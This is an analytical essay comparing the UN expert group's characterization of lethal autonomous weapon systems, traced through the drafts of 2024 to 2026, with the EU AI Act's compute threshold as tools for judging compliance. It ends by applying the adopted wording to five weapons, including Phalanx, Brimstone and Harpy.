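# Autonomy definitions and compute thresholds as tests of compliance

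## What a rule needs before anyone can check compliance

Government experts at the United Nations adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its provider shows otherwise.

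States argued for more than a decade over the first of these sentences and may still change it. The second depends on a number. The number looks like the better tool for an official judging whether a state or a company has complied, since nobody can dispute which of two figures is larger, but people can still dispute how to calculate the figure, and they can arrange their affairs to stay under it. The question is whether a number removes the ambiguity or moves it to measurement and evasion.

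### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The weapons text comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a framework convention holds the general provisions and separate protocols hold the prohibitions. There are five protocols so far, including one from 1995 that banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Any party may propose another protocol, and lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are the current candidate. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts began meeting informally on the subject in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties,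 has continued the work since 2017.

The GGE's September 2026 description is only a working characterization, and no state's treaty duties depend on it yet. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties to the CCW, at their review conference in November 2026, gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

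The CCW has 128 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, and they decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no party objects. The parties never quite wrote this rule down. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers all decisions to Article 8 of the Convention, under which new protocols pass "in the same manner as this Convention". Neither text contains the word "consensus", as Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute pointed out on Disarmament Insight (2011). The Convention itself passed without a vote in 1980 because the delegates could not agree on how to vote, according to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021). The parties kept to consensus out of habit, and a statement that the United Nations recorded for the Second Review Conference affirms that they had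 taken "no decisions" by vote.

In practice, every state has a veto. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the CCW's parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Two years later, according to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reports that opposition from a few powers, including the United States and Russia, still blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had earlier given up on the CCW and concluded those treaties outside it.

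The veto matters for compliance because a chair who needs 128 governments not to object has good reason to prefer a phrase that two of them can read differently. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the running draft of the talks, also includes the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so states can still use a definition that looks settled as a bargaining chip. Rosert, who wants the CCW to move to two-thirds majority voting, grants that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all agreed to. That advantage depends on states having the same understanding of what they agreed to.

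### Training compute, and why it stands in for capability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the model, comparing its output with the output its makers wanted, and adjusting the parameters to shrink the difference. Computers do all of this through additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to make it. This total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures the speed of the hardware.

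A chip that carried out 10^15 operations every second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need a little under twelve days. A developer therefore has to plan and budget for a run of this size, and needs a data centre to carry it out.

Legislators worry about what a model can do, for instance whether it can help someone attack a power grid. But capability is hard to establish before a model exists, and testers disagree about how to establish it afterwards. Training compute has tended to rise along with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the law uses compute mainly for ease, because the figure can identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly", and bring them to a regulator's attention.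 *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats it as an initial filter, and discusses it alongside alternatives such as risk estimates and direct evaluations of what a model can do. Neither paper defends compute as a measurement of danger. It is a proxy that officials can obtain early and easily, but it causes problems when a model's compute doesn't reflect how dangerous the model is.

### Four steps in judging compliance

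Whatever the kind of rule, the official who applies it has four tasks, and ambiguity can arise in any of them.

The first step in checking compliance is to decide whether the rule covers the case. If a soldier launches a drone towards an area and the drone picks its own target there, an official has to decide whether the launch was human intervention. Similarly, when a company adapts somebody else's AI model, an official has to decide whether the result is a new model. If the official wrongly decides that a case falls outside the rule, none of the rule's duties apply. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) the foundation for every later provision in the draft and urged states not to narrow that characterization.

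Then someone has to measure the relevant fact. For the weapon, this is whether the system can complete the whole sequence without a human acting in between, which may depend on a software setting that nobody can see from outside. For the model, it is the total number of operations, and someone must first decide which ones to count, including whether to count those used in abandoned trial runs or in producing synthetic training data.

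The party under the rule usually does the measuring and declares the result, so the next step is for someone else to verify the declaration. For example, a government might declare that an operator approves every strike, or a company might declare that its model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train. In both cases, the declaring party keeps the records that hold the best evidence. The number of operations is no harder to fake than the claim about operator approval, but it is somewhat easier to contradict, because an outsider who knows how many chips the company had, and for how long, can work out whether the figure is possible.

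The last step is responding to avoidance. A party may change what it does, or only how it describes it, so that the rule no longer applies but the activity it was meant to govern continues much as before. A weapons maker might add a confirmation button that operators press by reflex. A developer might stop a training run just below the compute threshold, then improve the model in ways the rule does not count. Some avoidance is lawful, so it needs separate treatment from lying. An inspector can catch a false declaration, but lawful avoidance usually calls for a change to the rule or an authority with the power to look beyond its wording.

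A rule can be clear at one step of a compliance check and unclear at the next. With a compute threshold, anyone can tell whether a given total exceeds the limit, but the threshold may still be useless in a particular case because the two sides disagree about what to include in the total.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated whether laws should use bright-line rules or standards. Under a bright-line rule, a plain fact, such as a number, is meant to settle how the law applies. A standard uses words like "reasonable" or "appropriate" and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. The usual example is traffic law, where a 50 km/h speed limit is a bright-line rule and "drive safely" is a standard.

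*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore typically take more work to make, because somebody has to determine in advance that, say, 50 is the right speed limit for a particular street. Standards take more work to use, because every driver has to guess what speed a court will call safe and every court has to work it out again. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn how it applies to what they are about to do.

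On that account, a rule should be most useful where the same question arises thousands of times, as it does on a road. Very large training runs are rare by comparison, so the main argument for a compute threshold has to be something other than the saving to courts and regulators. A better argument is that developers can know which duties will follow before they spend heavily on a run, since 10^25 floating-point operations is a clearer test than "dangerously capable". Standards also leave developers more room to argue afterwards that they complied, because what was "appropriate" depends partly on what the precautions would have cost, and the developer knows that better than the official does.

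Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how simple or complex a law is. The distinction matters here because a number looks simple. A threshold that came with forty pages on what to count would still be a rule, but a complex one.

Bright-line rules fit their purposes imperfectly. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes a rule as a generalization that people follow even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to spare guests annoyance, is over-inclusive because it excludes a placid spaniel and under-inclusive because it allows a screaming child. A compute threshold will likewise cover some large models that turn out mediocre and miss some small ones that turn out dangerous. Verbal definitions have the same problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues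 that the word "capable" in the GGE's text, read literally, could cover sensors that are not weapons, merely because they might feed data to one.

Another difficulty is what H. L. A. Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A general term has a core of cases that everyone accepts and a fringe where it is unclear whether the term applies. A by-law that forbids vehicles in the park clearly excludes a lorry, but it may or may not exclude a child's pedal car. "Intervention by a human being" and "training" both have such a fringe. In a law that sets a threshold for the computation used to train a model, the figure is about the only part without one.

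A speed limit shows why the method of measurement matters. A court relies on a device's reading to decide whether a car exceeded 50 km/h, and that reading can be wrong. A police radar measures only the part of a car's motion that points along the beam, so at an angle θ it shows the true speed multiplied by cos θ. With the radar 20 degrees off the line of travel, a car doing 52 km/h reads as 49, and a speeding driver appears to be within the law. Someone has to align and test the radar and decide what margin to allow for error. Drivers can also brake for a camera and speed up again after it. A numerical limit is still easier to check than a rule that only requires safe driving, because an engineer can determine whether the device was working and how large its error was.

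That gain, however, depends on the police having radar, which measures a car's speed from the roadside without the driver's help. Nobody can independently measure the compute used in a training run that has already finished in someone else's data centre.

### Triggers and caps

Two thresholds set at the same figure can have different effects. A trigger imposes duties without forbidding anything. The AI Act's threshold is a trigger, so a developer that passes it may continue but must notify the authorities and assess the model's risks. A cap is a threshold that nobody may cross, and some proposals for international treaties include one.

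The incentive to cheat differs between a trigger and a cap. Suppose a cheat faces a chance *p* of detection and a penalty *F*. Under a trigger, hiding a large run saves the cost of the duties, *D*, so cheating pays when *D* is greater than *p* × *F*. With invented figures, if the duties cost $5 million and the penalty is $100 million, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection passes 5%. Under a cap, the cheat gains the forbidden model itself, worth *V*. If *V* is $2 billion and the penalty is the same, cheating pays even when detection is certain. Unlike *D*, *V* probably grows as other parties comply, because the cheat then has something its rivals have given up.

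A cap therefore needs far heavier penalties, or inspectors who can stop a training run before it produces the model the developer wants. Timing matters less under a reporting trigger, because a late report is still useful.

Lawful avoidance also differs between triggers and caps. A developer whose planned run would land slightly above a trigger can trim it, losing a little capability but avoiding all of *D*, and the regulator loses sight of a model almost as strong as the ones it watches. A binding cap gives every ambitious developer a permanent reason to seek more capability from the same permitted total and to look for kinds of computation that aren't counted. Over-inclusion also does more harm under a cap. A trigger that catches a harmless model creates needless paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. A rough proxy is therefore much easier to defend for a trigger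 than for a cap.

The weapons text combines a trigger and a standard. Its characterization of LAWS is the trigger: it forbids nothing by itself, but it determines which weapons the prohibitions cover. According to Digital Watch's summary, the November 2024 draft included a ban on using LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is a standard. A state that successfully argues that its weapon doesn't fit the characterization escapes both the duties and the ban, and it can do so without saying anything false about how the weapon works.

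## How states argued over the meaning of "autonomous weapon", 2014 to 2026

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons before agreeing on a definition. In 2013, according to Digital Watch, they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", but did not explain what such systems were. In 2023 they gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument that might or might not be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes him rewriting a section mid-session, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes him presenting further changes online the following January. By September 2026 the group had spent 30 days in formal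 meetings on the text, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the conference's preparatory committee.

The United Nations produces these transcripts by speech recognition, so quotations from delegates may contain a wrong word. One transcript has "little force" where the delegates plainly meant "lethal force".

Most of the disputes were about weapons that armed forces already own. A close-in weapon system is a ship's gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, because no sailor could react in time. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to its target after launch. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has something to strike. Each disputed phrase would affect which of these counted as autonomous weapons.

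### "Fully" autonomous weapons or autonomous functions

Early in the talks, states disagreed about whether autonomy belongs to a whole machine or to particular functions. The ICRC took the second view. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, quotes the ICRC's definition as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Under that definition, a ship's close-in gun is an autonomous weapon even if sailors do everything else on board. The US Department of Defense had used a similar definition in its 2012 directive, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

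Britain used a far more demanding definition. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". The machine would have to understand what its commander wanted and work out for itself how to achieve it. Anything less was classed as automated. No weapon of the time came close to meeting this definition, so the British government could say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to acquire any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. The definition also suits current technology less well, because today's AI agents can interpret written orders to some extent.

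Russia narrowed the category differently, by limiting the term in its working papers to fully autonomous unmanned machines "other than ordnance". On its face, this wording excluded missiles and perhaps loitering munitions.

The choice of definition determined what states would have to give up under a ban. A state could promise to give up "fully" autonomous weapons without losing anything in its arsenal. The GGE's drafts followed the ICRC and the United States in describing weapons by their functions, which meant a ban could cover existing weapons. This probably explains why states later argued so stubbornly over single words.

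### Weapons that nobody can stop

The Netherlands proposed a different definition in a 2017 working paper. A weapon would count as autonomous if it selected and engaged targets that matched preset criteria, after a human had decided to deploy it knowing that nobody could stop the attack once it began. This gives an official something fairly concrete to check, but it can classify two weapons differently even though they find and strike targets in the same way. A loitering munition would count as autonomous if it had no radio link, but not if its crew could use one to call off the attack. An enemy who jammed that link would therefore change the weapon's legal class in mid-flight.

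China went further in a 2018 position paper, which defined autonomous weapons by five traits. The weapon had to be impossible to stop, be lethal, operate without human intervention or control for its whole task, kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in use to a degree that exceeded human expectations. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already unlawful, and few commanders would want one they couldn't switch off. China said the same year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under such a narrow definition the ban would have barely constrained China.

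Most of these traits reappear as duties in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS. Under the draft, states should ensure that they can deactivate a system in a timely manner and that it cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without a human, for instance by learning in the field. The draft also prohibits the use of inherently indiscriminate systems. Moving a trait from the definition to the duties reverses its effect. An off switch exempts a weapon from regulation under the Chinese list, but is something states should ensure it has under the draft.

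### "Identify and/or select"

The chair's draft of November 2024 covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025 the wording was "identify, select, and engage". A weapon now has to do all three by itself to be covered, whereas before it had to engage the target but didn't have to both identify and select it.

Suppose an analyst identifies ten trucks as hostile, and a drone then selects and engages three of them. The 2024 wording covers this drone, but the 2025 wording arguably does not, because a human did the identifying. The same is true of a system that identifies targets, has a person select among them, and then fires.

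Italy and France favoured requiring autonomy in all three functions. Norway did not, and told the GGE on 31 August 2026 that accepting the change had been "a big concession", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that morning's meeting. South Africa wanted to tighten the phrase again, to "positively identify", hoping to make accountability clearer. Norway replied that weapons unable to identify their targets reliably were more worrying, and that South Africa's wording would leave such weapons out. The exchange shows that a safety requirement written into a definition can easily exclude the weapons that fail to meet it.

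### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" has been in the title of the talks from the start. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, does not define the word, and it protects people from injury as well as death. The December 2025 draft therefore uses "lethal" in its main sentence only as part of the weapon's name, and adds that a system stays within the category even when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

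Several governments found this too broad. According to the United Nations transcript of the August meeting, the United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force" in the main sentence. Russia preferred "causing death to a person", arguing that the text would otherwise cover attacks on empty infrastructure and exceed the group's mandate. China wanted the system to be "designed primarily to cause death to persons". According to the afternoon transcript, it worried about munitions that light up or mark a battlefield and might kill someone by accident.

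The design test would have excluded the most weapons. Norway pointed out that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which soldiers then put to various uses, so the category would shrink to weapons built for use against people. Norway also called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". The chair cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be excellent against tanks. A test based on actual deaths raised a different problem, because nobody could classify a weapon until it had been fired and the casualties counted.

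Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon severed a civilian's limb without killing them. The chair answered that he needed the words on lethal force to get consensus, and that the sub-paragraph about non-lethal uses protected Panama's position. Russia, which shared some of Panama's doubts about "lethal force", suggested "lethal consequences". Four days later the group adopted "in a way that results in loss of life", which is close to Russia's suggestion.

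The governments that wanted the main sentence to mention loss of life got that, but in a weakened form. Before the adoption, the chair read out a set of understandings, which appear in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. On this reading, the definition covers a drone sold for destroying radars if it can also kill the radar's crew. The phrase about loss of life probably excludes few weapons with an explosive warhead.

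### "Functionally integrated"

An autonomous weapon can be a single object, such as a loitering munition, or a radar, software and a launcher in separate places that together do the same job. Russia said in the United Nations transcript that the description had to cover both arrangements, and Mexico thought the words "functionally integrated" were crucial for the same reason. Israel feared that those words would also cover outside sources of information that were not part of the weapon, and proposed "integral" components instead. India was concerned that many of the components have more civilian uses than military ones. The United States said that the term "really doesn't work for us" and wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any one component, identifies and engages the target.

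The chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" that afternoon. He told delegates that the new wording had the same meaning and was less likely to sound different in different languages. Britain welcomed the change because the old term had no agreed meaning.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari disputes that the meaning stayed the same. Writing for EJIL: Talk!, he gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they do operate together. If he is right, the replacement phrase is broader than the one Israel objected to as too broad. In a network of sensors and launchers, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and the roles may change with the next target. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination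 counts as the weapon. This matters because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons for legality, and they need to know what to review.

### Targets that a human has chosen

Every weapon attacks something that a human has in some sense chosen, so the drafters had to say how much advance choice stops a system from counting as an autonomous weapon. Under the December 2025 draft, a human operator setting the parameters of the target was not enough to exclude a system. By June 2026 the chair had kept that idea and added an exemption for systems when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

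Turkey said it would discuss drafting changes only if the exemption stayed in full. Brazil understood the exemption to be for fire-and-forget weapons, and Czechia asked the group to be careful not to cover air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. China wanted to go further and delete the sentence that keeps weapons with preset target criteria in the category, because the sentence might cover ordinary missiles. Norway called the June version "a marked step back" from the previous one, according to the United Nations transcript.

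States disagreed over the word "group". In ordinary speech, an officer who sends a drone to attack the tanks in a valley has determined a group of targets. Pakistan argued that if a description such as "tanks" were enough, the exemption would leave the rule with little effect. A munition sent over a wide area against a whole category of objects, choosing when to strike, would fall outside the rule, although it was the kind of weapon that had prompted the talks. The ICRC and several states proposed replacing "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets". The chair declined because a list of specific targets makes the word "group" unnecessary, and Russia said it could not accept the change. Mexico preferred to remove the reference to a group.

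Brazil also raised the problem of delay between choosing a target and striking it. If a drone strikes a vehicle a minute after an officer picks it out, the officer still knows roughly what is around it, but a drone that hunts for the vehicle for two days may find it parked outside a school. Brazil therefore wanted the exemption to apply only if the officer also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair tried "and the moment of engagement" instead, but states that own ordinary missiles objected because the added condition would make the exemption harder to qualify for. Singapore pointed out in the United Nations transcript that nobody who launches a torpedo at a moving ship knows the exact moment of impact, so a torpedo might have counted as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", which would keep the torpedo exempt but make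 the test vaguer. Although Brazil was worried about duration, it had not proposed a limit in hours.

The chair's understandings of 4 September settled, at least on the record, what counts as a specific group. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it is one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If the system picks its own targets within a category, that category is not a specific group and the system remains covered. Pakistan had asked for almost exactly this statement. None of the understandings deals with how long a weapon may search.

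### The drafts compared

The main changes over these 22 months were as follows.

| | November 2024 | December 2025 | Paragraph 25, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | a combination "operating together" |
| What the system does by itself | identifies and/or selects, and engages | identifies, selects and engages | is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |
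| Death in the main sentence | only in the weapon's name | only in the weapon's name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Targets a human has chosen | no exemption | no exemption; parameters set by a human do not exclude the system | exemption for a specific target or specific group of targets |

The changes in three of these rows narrowed the category, while the one in the first row may have widened it. The wording on human intervention also changed, less noticeably. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS described a system working without intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks". The main sentence that EJIL: Talk! quotes from the adopted report ends with "a human being operating the system" and no longer mentions the tasks. A government could now argue that a pilot who steers a drone but leaves the targeting to its software is intervening. That argument would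 have been much harder to make under the older wording.

### What the states accepted on 4 September

The chair asked governments whether they could live with the text, not whether they agreed with it. Several said they thought they were accepting little. Pakistan had said at the start of the week that the paragraph was a characterization rather than a definition, and that it did not by itself prohibit or permit anything.

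Turkey put a longer list of reservations on record, which the United Nations transcript gives in full. It said the elements created no new legal obligations and did not prejudge the nature of any later instrument. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, read the word "must" in the text as reflecting only the duties a state already had. It regarded the characterization as descriptive and open to change, and said the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and did not demand constant direct control of a weapon. It also held that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey was nevertheless ready to join the consensus, which these reservations allowed it to do without changing any of its practices.

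Austria, on the other side of the argument, told the preparatory committee the following week that the result was well below its expectations. According to the United Nations transcript, it complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It still called the common understanding no minor feat and wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations.

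Sari's article, subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", argues that the formula leaves open key questions that will return in any negotiation. The chair chose the phrase "operate together" because states had understood the previous one differently, which supports his argument. Norway said that the relation between the two sentences on human-chosen targets was unclear, and called this "constructive ambiguity" for later work. But states disagree less on some points than on others. The chair's statements rule out a test of design purpose and a group defined only by its type. When he invited comments on them, only Turkey spoke, and it began by saying it would not discuss paragraph 25. The other states' silence is weak evidence that they agreed, since it came at the end of a long week. If a later protocol repeats the wording, however, lawyers can cite the statements as part of its drafting history.

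### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. But a large group of states wanted to move straight to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

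*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold supports a treaty, and some of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed the plan, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft on screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

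The GGE will therefore spend its two extra years, 2027 and 2028, drafting an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, as welcoming "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are accurate, because the group has a new drafting task but any party can still prevent the draft from becoming law.

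### Whether the definition was the obstacle

Analysts have often cited the lack of an agreed definition as a main reason there is no treaty. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) listed the definition and human control among the key disagreements. Liu thought that the GGE might well fail to reach consensus, and that negotiations might not begin before the end of 2026 even if it succeeded. Negotiations did not begin, although the GGE reached consensus.

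On 31 August the United States said that the group was very close on the characterization but asked for four changes. It wanted "functionally integrated" removed, lethality included, "human" changed to "human being", and a phrase about the characteristics of targets deleted. The adopted text included the first three changes. It also met Russia's main requests, which were that the wording cover systems made of separate units and that it mention death. Even so, both countries then opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. None of the words that Russia reportedly struck out in November came from the description of the weapon.

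US and Russian opposition was also public by the time the conference opened. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported it on the day the GGE adopted its text, and *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported similar opposition on the morning of the conference's opening.

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory committee that IHL already applies in full to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It added that such systems could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how humans control them. The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist, and had argued in a 2018 working paper that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Both governments'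 legal argument has some force, because the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm bind anyone who launches an attack, whatever the weapon.

France remarked during the drafting that systems outside the characterization remain subject to international humanitarian law. A government that believes existing law is enough can therefore accept almost any characterization of the weapon, provided that no new duty depends on it.

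The argument is weaker on what existing law requires. Most governments at the conference held that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. Turkey raised the same difficulty in its reservations, where it denied that several of the text's "must" provisions are settled law for every state. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each government decides what human control means, an outside official has no common standard for judging them.

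The dispute over wording was not necessarily a pretext throughout. Israel, Turkey and Czechia were protecting weapons or capabilities that they could name, and would presumably do so again in a treaty negotiation. The September consensus is also a poor guide to what states would accept as binding, because they reached it on the understanding that it bound nobody. One way to test whether wording is a government's real objection is to ask whether it would sign a treaty that used its preferred wording. China's position in 2018 suggests that it would have signed a ban that covered almost no weapons. Russia's position in 2026 was that it would not sign, whatever the wording. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the resistance to innovation, military advantage and great-power status, which fits the Russian and American record better than any dispute over paragraph 25.

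On 31 August, four days before the GGE adopted its report, Ireland told the group that trying to agree on an "exact watertight characterization" before negotiations was "futile", and that the precise language might not even exist. The Stop Killer Robots count partly supports this, since just over half of the CCW's parties were ready to negotiate on a text that was still changing. But a state with borderline weapons has good reason to want to know what a treaty would cover before it agrees to write one. Norway advised starting with a broad definition, because states find it easier to narrow a definition later than to widen it. The GGE instead narrowed the definition in its last months, and it will begin drafting from that text in 2027.

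## Deciding whether a particular weapon is covered

Paragraph 25 does not bind any state yet, but an official can already test weapons against it, much as the delegates did while they were drafting it. The adopted wording comes down to four questions, in this order:

1. Which weapons and technological components are operating together?
2. Can the combination identify, select and engage a target, and could the engagement kill someone?
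3. Can it do so without intervention by a human being operating the system?
4. Did the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or the specific group of targets?

A weapon fits the characterization if it can do all of this alone and nobody determined the specific target. An engineer with full access could establish a weapon type's components and capability before anyone fires it. But whether someone determined the target can vary between attacks, so the same missile can fit the characterization in one attack and not in another.

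When a weapon is part of a network, it is hard to decide which components to count. Pakistan accepted the words "operate together" on the understanding that they cover systems spread over separate units, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Australia said in the same meeting that the aim was not to capture decision-support systems that merely provide information. An official could respect both statements by working back from the warhead and counting only the parts the system needs to identify, select or engage. The wording does not require this narrower reading, which differs from the literal one that worried Sari at EJIL: Talk!

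"Intervention" also needs a working definition. A sailor who watches a gun and could stop it has arguably not intervened if the gun would have fired the same shots with nobody watching.

### Five weapons

A ship's close-in gun has its own radar. The American Phalanx, for instance, uses it to search for incoming objects, calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and in automatic mode fires at those that do. The crew decides when to switch that mode on, but nobody picks the individual missile, so the gun falls inside the characterization. Under the chair's recorded understandings, it makes no difference that navies buy the gun to destroy missiles rather than people, and it can kill people anyway. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso fired again at a target drone that was already falling, hit another American ship and killed an officer.

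It is unclear whether states meant to cover the gun. Czechia, for one, did not want the text to cover air defences. A note in the US Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) goes further, stating that the CCW discussions exclude existing weapons. That would exclude the gun, which navies have used for over forty years. But the main sentence of paragraph 25 has no exception for existing weapons, so a state that wants its guns left out would need an express exclusion clause, a remedy Varella mentioned in 2025.

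With a typical fire-and-forget missile, the pilot locks the seeker on to one vehicle before launch and the missile follows it. The pilot has identified and selected the target, so the missile is not covered. It would still be exempt even if the seeker keeps re-identifying the vehicle in flight, because a human determined the specific target.

Missiles that find their target after launch are harder to classify. Britain's Brimstone was designed to use its own radar to search an area for armoured vehicles. If the crew has seen a particular column of tanks and fires at that column, the tanks are a specific group of targets in the chair's sense. If the crew only believes that there are tanks in the valley, the missile chooses from the class "tanks", and the attack falls inside the characterization. An observer on the ground could not tell the two cases apart, because the same missile would hit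 the same kind of vehicle in both.

As Turkey pointed out, the condition about the moment of engagement that the chair proposed on 31 August would have covered even the simple missile. The understandings the chair put on record on 4 September, in another United Nations transcript, deal only with who determined the targets, and on that basis the missile is not covered.

Israel's Harpy is the standard example of a radar-hunting loitering munition. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the radar. According to the Congressional Research Service, its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and some analysts think it already qualifies as a LAWS. Paragraph 25 supports their view. The munition selects which radar to hit, and the paragraph does not exclude a system because its crew described a kind of target in advance.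 It also makes no difference that the target is an object, because the explosion can kill the radar's operators.

However, a crew might send a Harpy after one radar whose position it knows. The crew could then claim the exemption, which would apply as long as that radar was the only one transmitting. If that radar shuts down and another starts up nearby, the munition may strike a target that nobody determined. A Harpy can wait for hours, the kind of delay that worried Brazil, so the official would have to ask what the crew knew about the area and how old that knowledge was.

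Suppose a pilot steers a small attack drone by video and marks a particular vehicle. Jamming then cuts the link, and software holds the drone's course for the last few seconds. The drone falls outside the definition because the software only follows the vehicle the pilot chose. How long it does so doesn't matter. A drone that spent an hour following a truck its pilot chose would also be outside, but one that chose between two trucks in its final second would have selected a target. The doubt is about what the software does when it loses the vehicle behind smoke or a tree. If it flies on or aborts, the drone is still outside the definition. If it looks for the nearest similar shape, it can identify and select a target as well as engage it, so the drone would be covered.

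The last case is a targeting system that proposes strikes, each of which a human operator must approve. If the system cannot release a weapon without that approval, it cannot act without intervention and falls outside the definition. But many such systems could also run without the approval step. A system with an automatic mode can act alone even if nobody uses that mode, so it meets the capability test and its owner has to rely on the exemption. Whether the exemption applies depends on whether an operator who accepts a machine's suggestion has "determined" the target, because the chair spoke of targets that the personnel "have themselves determined". An operator who checks the imagery and sometimes refuses can fairly claim to have done so, but it is hard to say the same of one who approves every strike.

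### What an outsider can see

All five answers depend on facts that can't be seen from a distance, largely because the same airframe can be used in several ways. A later version of Brimstone lets the aircrew mark a target with a laser, and the Harpy's successor, the Harop, carries a camera that lets an operator direct it. A photograph of such a weapon on its launcher shows almost nothing about how the crew will use it.

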